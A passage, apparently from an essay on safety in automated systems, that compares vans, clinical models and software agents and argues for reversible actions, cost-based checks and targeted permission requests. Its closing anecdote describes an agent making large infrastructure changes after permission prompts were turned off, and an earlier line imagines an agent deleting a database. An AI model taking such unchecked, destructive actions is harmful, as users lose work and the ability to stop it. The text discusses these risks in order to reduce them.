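| Software agent | None, unless someone uses the time to check | The user or the owner of the system | Messages that may look the same for test and live systems |

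Halving a van's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter, but a software agent that deletes a database does the same damage at any speed. For a software agent, the closest equivalent to driving slowly is taking actions that someone can undo. If a cloud service keeps deleted data for a week, the user has a week to notice the mistake.

An agent can usually wait for an answer more safely than a van, which may be blocking a road. If a check takes one minute and a mistaken deletion loses eight hours of work, then under the rule used earlier for icy roads, the agent should check whenever the chance that the system is live exceeds 1 in 480, or about 0.2%. Few agents could be sure enough that the system isn't live to skip the check. If agents asked before every small step, users would soon start approving without reading, so developers should save the questions for actions that are hard to undo.

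A clinical model's inputs are the least likely to reveal its mistakes. A robot that slips can change its next step, but a pneumonia model's inputs don't change when a patient it rated as low-risk dies at home. The hospital therefore has to follow up the patients it sends home, including those who never return. It also has to record the care they received, or the next model trained on its data could have the same gap.

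Software agents have one advantage over the other systems, because many programs can list the effects of a command without carrying it out. This helps only if the list identifies which systems are live and somebody reads it before the agent continues. Grigorev had turned off the requests for permission, so the agent was already making changes while he was still wondering why the plan contained a hundred new systems.
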